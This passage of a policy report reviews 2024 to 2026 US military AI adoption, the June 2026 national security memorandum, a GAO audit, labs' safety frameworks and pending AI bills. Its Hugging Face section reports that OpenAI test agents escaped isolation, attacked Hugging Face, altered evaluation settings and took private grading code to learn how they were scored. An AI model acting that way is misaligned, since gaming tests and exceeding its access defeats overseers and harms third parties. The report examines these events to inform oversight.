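The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, conducted a classified review of several language models in November 2024. It concluded that Grok had security problems that other models, including Anthropic's Claude, did not. The warning deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok but did not ban it.

Under President Biden, CDAO also declined to pursue Grok. According to the Wall Street Journal, officials found it hard to trace the data behind the model, considered its guardrails weak and thought xAI had not done enough to test its own system for flaws by attacking it. In July 2025, under President Trump, the same office awarded xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each.

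A team studying AI at GSA, the civilian government's buying office, told top officials in a report that Grok's safety problems "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that without extra filters Grok was too ready to do harmful things that users asked for. People who had reviewed Grok for the government also told the newspaper that the model was more vulnerable than others to "data poisoning", in which someone plants false or manipulated data to corrupt what a model learns.

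The Pentagon's own responsible-AI team had also circulated memos up the chain of command, in which it described Grok's safety issues and questioned whether it met government standards on ethics. The team's head, Matthew Johnson, stepped down in mid-February 2026. People familiar with the matter said he left partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought in the push to expand AI. Johnson has not confirmed this. When asked for comment, he pointed to a farewell post in which he praised his staff and wrote that they were "continually faced with impossible situations".

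#### Approval for classified use

Later that month, xAI and the Pentagon reached a deal to use Grok in classified systems, according to an Axios report that Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited in a letter to Hegseth. xAI had accepted the "any lawful use" terms that Anthropic had refused. Until then, the military had relied on Anthropic's model, Claude.

The department had some reasons to discount the warnings. The NSA review was 15 months old by the time of the deal, and AI companies replace their models several times in that time. GSA's criticism applied to versions without guards, and the Pentagon could add its own guards. Officials had also found Grok good at imitating an enemy in war games, where a model that refuses unpleasant requests is less useful. But the more recent findings on data poisoning and the objections of the Pentagon's own team did not depend on a 2024 model.

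Warren asked Hegseth to say by 30 March whether the department had tested Grok at all, which safeguards would prevent leaks, and whether xAI had fixed the problems that the NSA, GSA and Johnson's team had raised. The documents she identified, starting with the agreement itself, would show whether the department skipped the tests. Her questions alone do not prove that it did.

None of the three groups of reviewers appears to have had the power to stop the deal. Their warnings informed a decision that somebody else made, as reviewers' warnings about Bard did at Google.

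#### The civilian platform that left Grok out

GSA runs USAi, a site where federal employees can experiment with different AI models. In early 2026 GSA officials were told to put xAI's logo on it. They did, but at the end of February the site offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that xAI's Grok was missing largely because of safety concerns.

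Safety concerns kept Grok off GSA's own site, but GSA still offered it to other agencies. Josh Gruenbaum, a GSA official, told the newspaper that the agency had reviewed xAI under its established procedures and stood by its decision to keep Grok "on schedule", meaning in the catalogue from which agencies buy.

#### From approval to use

In February a Pentagon spokesman said that Grok would join GenAI.mil "in the very near future". The department added it six months later, on 31 August 2026, along with ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Department of War announcement calls the product Grok for Government and lists Starshield AI as its supplier. Both chatbots have clearance for sensitive unclassified work, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Department Of War Deploys ChatGPT Mil, Grok For Government On GenAI.mil*.

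Officials had expected ChatGPT to follow Gemini soon after the December launch, but *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that it arrived after months of security testing. If the testing caused the delay, the authorization process could still hold back a tool nearly eight months after Hegseth had told leaders to remove blockers. The same process may have delayed Grok, but the department has not said so or published its testers' findings.

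The February deal permitted classified use of Grok. According to the White House, the department announced agreements in May with eight AI companies to bring their products onto its classified networks, though The Next Web counted seven. Neither the agreements nor the August launch on an unclassified site shows that anyone is using Grok for classified work.

Demand for a replacement was growing, though. By September the department was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. A replacement had to be ready by then, so a contract dispute had set the deadline for reviewing the remaining models.

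### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI for the military, the intelligence agencies and others that do national security work. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and set requirements for both speed and safety.

Agencies must make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". They had 120 days, until 3 October, to change their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly bring in new models from several vendors.

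On safety, the memorandum uses the word "assurance". Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is:

- reliable, meaning that it performs as required under given conditions
- robust, so that it keeps working in conditions its designers did not intend
- steerable, so that people can shape its internal behavior toward their objectives
- controllable, so that people can monitor it and correct it

The memorandum requires "rigorous" testing, whereas Hegseth's January memo mentions testing mainly as a possible obstacle. Because the president outranks the department's waiver board, the board should also find it harder to excuse a system from testing altogether.

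But the memorandum does not require the department to finish the tests before it uses the models. The order to supply models without delay applied from June, while a governance policy for national security AI was not due until 3 September, and standard testing methods and a joint strategy for managing AI risks were not due until 3 October. Grok and ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil on 31 August, before either deadline. The department could still test them with its existing methods, and it apparently did test ChatGPT's security.

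The governance policy could supply the missing rule by requiring national security agencies to assess some AI systems before deploying them. Trump told officials to make the policy consistent, "to the extent appropriate," with OMB's memo for civilian agencies, which requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys high-impact AI. That wording allows officials to copy the requirement or leave it out.

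The memorandum is stricter about vendors than about unfinished tests. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. An agency head who wants an exception must report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days, and the exception can last no longer than a year. The January memo sets no such limits on the Barrier Removal Board's waivers.

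Outside groups read the order very differently. Writing for a group that campaigns for responsible AI, Rocco praised the order in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* and highlighted its updated military policies and plans to hire more technical experts. The privacy group EPIC complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the order "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The text partly supports both views. It lists safety duties with named officials and dates, but leaves those officials to write most of the content of the duties.

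### GAO's audit of the responsible-AI program

Much of the assurance work should fall to the people who run the department's "Responsible AI" program, but GAO found that there were very few of them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, describes the program as the department's way of making AI safe and trustworthy, "with a goal of speeding AI adoption". The theory is that soldiers will use a system sooner if they have grounds to trust it. Without those grounds, they may hold back, as did the Air Force leader who would not use GenAI.mil without guidance.

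A 2023 memo had authorized ten posts for the program in CDAO, including an AI ethicist. Only three were filled in February 2026, the month Johnson left. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that CDAO was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" while it reorganized after its move under Michael.

The program's plan dates from 2022 and consists of 64 tasks, which the department calls lines of effort. In April 2026 the department's own records listed 29 of them (45%) as incomplete. The count does not show how important the incomplete tasks are. One of the first tasks the department finished was to have each part of the organization name a lead for responsible AI, which is useful but much easier than building a test for a targeting system.

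A council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a generative AI toolkit. Four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during the gap that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Air Force had trouble learning how others did things while it set up its own oversight. The council has started meeting again but has no charter, so GAO warned that it could stop again.

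GAO also asked ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The answers, as summarized in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, were mixed:

| Question about the project | Answers from ten respondents |
|---|---|
| Had the office identified operational risks? | Six yes, four no |
| Would anyone monitor the outputs continuously after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |
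| Did any of its requirements match the responsible-AI tenets? | Four said none did |

Ten projects are too few to represent a department that had reported 378 AI uses and thought the real number was probably higher. Some of the "no" answers may also come from projects that were still at an early stage. The obstacles respondents described are more informative. The Marine Corps could not get the responsible-AI tools in its classified environment, where mistakes may be most dangerous. The Air Force said it could not see enough of the data or algorithms in vendors' proprietary models, a problem that would prevent a thorough review even if reviewers had much longer than 30 days.

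News coverage of the audit contrasted the Pentagon's ambitions with its oversight. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reported that projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the department's guidelines. That is accurate, but the dates do not support blaming Hegseth's orders for it. GAO ran its survey between June and August 2025, months before GenAI.mil, and the council had stopped meeting before Trump returned to office. The oversight staff were already stretched when Hegseth told three million people to start using AI and gave the department 30 days to deploy each new model.

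GAO recommended a charter for the council and a plan to meet the program's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email. GAO lists both recommendations as open and gives no date for completing them.

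## AI companies' rules for using and releasing their own models, 2025 to 2026

The Pentagon wants new AI models within 30 days of release, but the companies that make them decide for themselves when a model is ready. Up to 2025, most disputes over the companies' testing were about launches, including those over Microsoft's India test and OpenAI's single week of tests for GPT-4o. By 2026 the companies were also relying on unreleased models for their own coding and research, so a model could do harm before its release to customers.

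OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's main AI lab) and Anthropic each publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company said in August 2026 that it would revise it. The current versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* date from 2026. Under all three, the company takes extra precautions once a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning that it is good enough at something dangerous. The frameworks differ on whether the precautions must be ready before anyone uses the model.

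### What must come first

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Safeguards, if the model has "High" capability | An approved safety case, if the model reaches a critical capability level | Approval by the officer in charge of the policy |
| Before use inside the company | Safeguards during development, if the model has "Critical" capability | A safety case review, for large-scale use of models with advanced AI research skills | The same officer's approval; a published risk analysis can come later |
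| Who decides | Senior management, advised by a safety group | A corporate governance body | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy |

OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability and during development for those with "Critical" capability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. An advisory group still makes recommendations and OpenAI's leaders still decide, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. One early review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention to models used inside the company but criticized OpenAI for rarely specifying how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

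Of the three rules, Google DeepMind's comes closest to blocking a release until risk review is finished. It requires a safety case, a written argument that the company has reduced a model's severe risks to an acceptable level. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said that a governance body would review each case, with general release "occurring only if it is approved". That September, Google DeepMind (2025) extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research skills. The approvers still work for the company that wants to launch, since Google (2026) names the body that approves model releases as Google DeepMind's own Launch Review forum.

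The February wording also covers only general availability, so a limited preview might not need approval. In 2023, Google described Bard as an experiment, and its reviewers lost their say on whether to launch it. The April 2026 version raised the security standard for models that people could misuse, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged its new governance section thin and its external accountability limited. Outside researchers who examined one of Google DeepMind's published safety cases in 2026 found substantive new concerns that affected how far anyone could rely on it for decisions.

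Anthropic's process makes the most information public, but the company can publish much of it after deciding to use or release a model. A Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report approved by the officer and the chief executive. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. If staff start using a model on 1 March and the company reaches that conclusion on 20 March, the analysis is due on 19 April, after seven weeks of use.

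When Anthropic needs an external review, that review can also finish after executives have approved the report. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days, so their verdict may come five weeks after the approval. The company says it will try to have external reviews finished before the board's review, and may later require this.

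### If a rival moves first

*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported the clause that drew the most attention in OpenAI's 2025 revision of its rules. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and still keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

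Google DeepMind similarly wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic changed its rules the most. Its original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The May 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* already allowed the company to use interim measures if it could not install the required safeguards at once. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further by separating what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

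Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead with a model that can automate AI research, it will wait for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise covers the most likely case, a close race against at least one rival without strong safety measures. In that case, Anthropic may go ahead by arguing that its model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already create. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both approve the Risk Report.

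Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful one sets the pace, and the careful company loses the chance to do safety research on the best models. That could well be true, but a promise to pause was useful mainly because it would bind the company when pausing would hurt it. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, objected in the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewritten policy broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

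Smaller revisions have loosened some rules and tightened others. Anthropic's history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) records that in 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic disclosed the missed deadline itself and said, plausibly, that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests. In April 2026 it gave the trust power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In July it stopped sharing fully unredacted Risk Reports with all regular staff and set a minimum of 200 readers instead.

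### One day of review for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, to help them defend software. Management chose this restriction; Anthropic's safety policy did not require it. Even the policy's current version has no threshold for hacking, though it has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research.

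The review before internal use was much shorter than the one before release. The Mythos Preview system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, describes an "alignment assessment before internal deployment", a check on whether the model behaves as its developers intend. A team from several research groups had 24 hours to test an early version before colleagues could use it widely as an agent. The version passed, and internal use began on 24 February.

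Anthropic had not held such a review before, and *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the security think tank IST, called it an important and overlooked detail. A one-day review is better than none, and it delays research so little that staff have little reason to evade it. But it can miss a lot, since testers needed two months to find some of GPT-4's dangers. IST notes that nearly all the severe incidents Anthropic reported involved earlier internal versions of Mythos, and that Anthropic considered the final model "greatly improved". If the version that passed on 24 February was one of those earlier versions, the review missed faults that surfaced only in later use or testing.

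On the same day, version 3.0 of the policy took effect and Anthropic published its first Risk Report. The timing led to questions about whether the report should have covered Mythos. The July revision makes such gaps easier to defend, because a Risk Report now describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If a model enters internal use after that date, the company can cover it in a separate analysis or the next report.

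The one-day review appears to have become a regular step. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on the "pre-internal-deployment review process".

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills when some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unapproved message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation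 settings and retrieved private grading code.

Requiring approval before release could not have prevented this, because the agents were still under review. Most rules that require review before use are written as if the risk began only with use. But testing a capable hacking agent already involves using it, so the test needs its own safeguards before it starts.

OpenAI described its response in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August:

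1. Immediately after the break-in, it paused its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then let each workload resume once staff had judged it safe, some of them only after changes.
2. It stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
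3. On 7 August it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have "Critical" hacking ability, the level at which its framework requires safeguards during development. It applied its strictest security rules to Astra, and many Astra workloads were still paused when it published its account.
4. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run also remained on hold, while it looked for more evidence on smaller runs that its training and safeguards worked.

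OpenAI's monitoring had not covered all internal training runs, and the company later extended it. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing required for the activity it monitors. When the system raises its most serious kind of alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The pauses on Astra are good evidence that a rule worked, because OpenAI stopped valuable research until the safeguards were ready, at what it called "great cost". However, the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which strengthened its rules only after its agents had attacked another firm. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) interpreted the announcement as an admission that the company's safety rules were out of date.

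California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). The state has yet to prove this. OpenAI's August account shows that stronger isolation was possible, but US courts generally don't accept repairs made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence. The suit still matters for sequencing rules because it could make a company answer in court for how it tests an unreleased model.

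### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic slowed the development and release of new models without waiting for an accident. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Hugo Rojas, 2026) reported that the company had moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work such as alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced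 models.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Three weeks earlier, however, Anthropic had told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic reached that conclusion. In August the company had estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models.

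Meeting the threshold triggers plans for better security, fuller records of internal AI work and outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports, but it does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic has admitted to investors that it has in the past recognized a significant acceleration only after it happened. If it is late to recognize that the threshold has been met, these measures will start late too.

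The second measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic "will not apply that model to research aimed at improving" future models' capabilities. Amodei describes this as an experiment and wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. The 14 days give reviewers time they might not otherwise have had. But as he words it, researchers can start using the model for that research on day 15 even if the review is unfinished or the reviewers are not satisfied, unless another rule stops them.

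Forecasters think both measures buy little time. The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, estimated that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought the true figure slightly higher. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The waiting period does more, if the company keeps it up as AI takes over AI research:

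| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months* | 3.5 to 5 months* | 126 days |

*Lifland's estimates are for a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its figures do not independently confirm Lifland's. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers can continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

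*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving near a cliff in thick fog. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Both have a point, because six weeks is a real commercial sacrifice for one company but barely delays the whole field. The forecasts also leave out what Anthropic does with the time. If it makes the weights much harder to steal, the delay was worth more than three days.

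### The argument for voluntary rules

In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends voluntary rules as a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a safety practice is workable and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy it. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

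Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but doubts the strategy. To lead on safety, Anthropic also tries to lead on capability, which speeds up everyone else. That is a bad tradeoff if Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low, as Mowshowitz believes. Recruits may also praise whatever they think Anthropic wants praised.

In July 2026, 1,386 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Amodei partly agrees, since he now wants legislation as well as voluntary steps. Under his proposal, companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks each time they start training it or using it internally, and the government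 could block training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland expects the government's judgments to be contentious but prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

### Outside checks

In June 2026 the US government had Anthropic's best models withdrawn for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's too, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported on a new federal process that could influence how companies develop and use advanced models. Many of its details are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether a company must wait for the government's results before it launches a model. Secrecy may protect sensitive findings about weapons or hacking,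 but it also hides any launch that went ahead against the testers' advice.

Parekh wrote that in September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down, but that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already disagreed with it. That fall's White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged companies to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Amodei writes that the accord "advocated" such steps, not that it required them. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators. Their access could let them check whether a company finished its review before use began, which outsiders have rarely been able to do.

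Congress is considering stronger powers. As of 4 December it had three major proposals, none of them law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on what happens before a launch:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
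- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, whereas a power to block a release works only if an official acts in time. Requiring approval also gives the regulator more power to delay a harmless model, and a company would have good reason to blame an understaffed office for the delay. Approval before release would not cover internal tests like the one at OpenAI, but Amodei's proposal and the SAFE AI Act's evaluators come closer to covering them.
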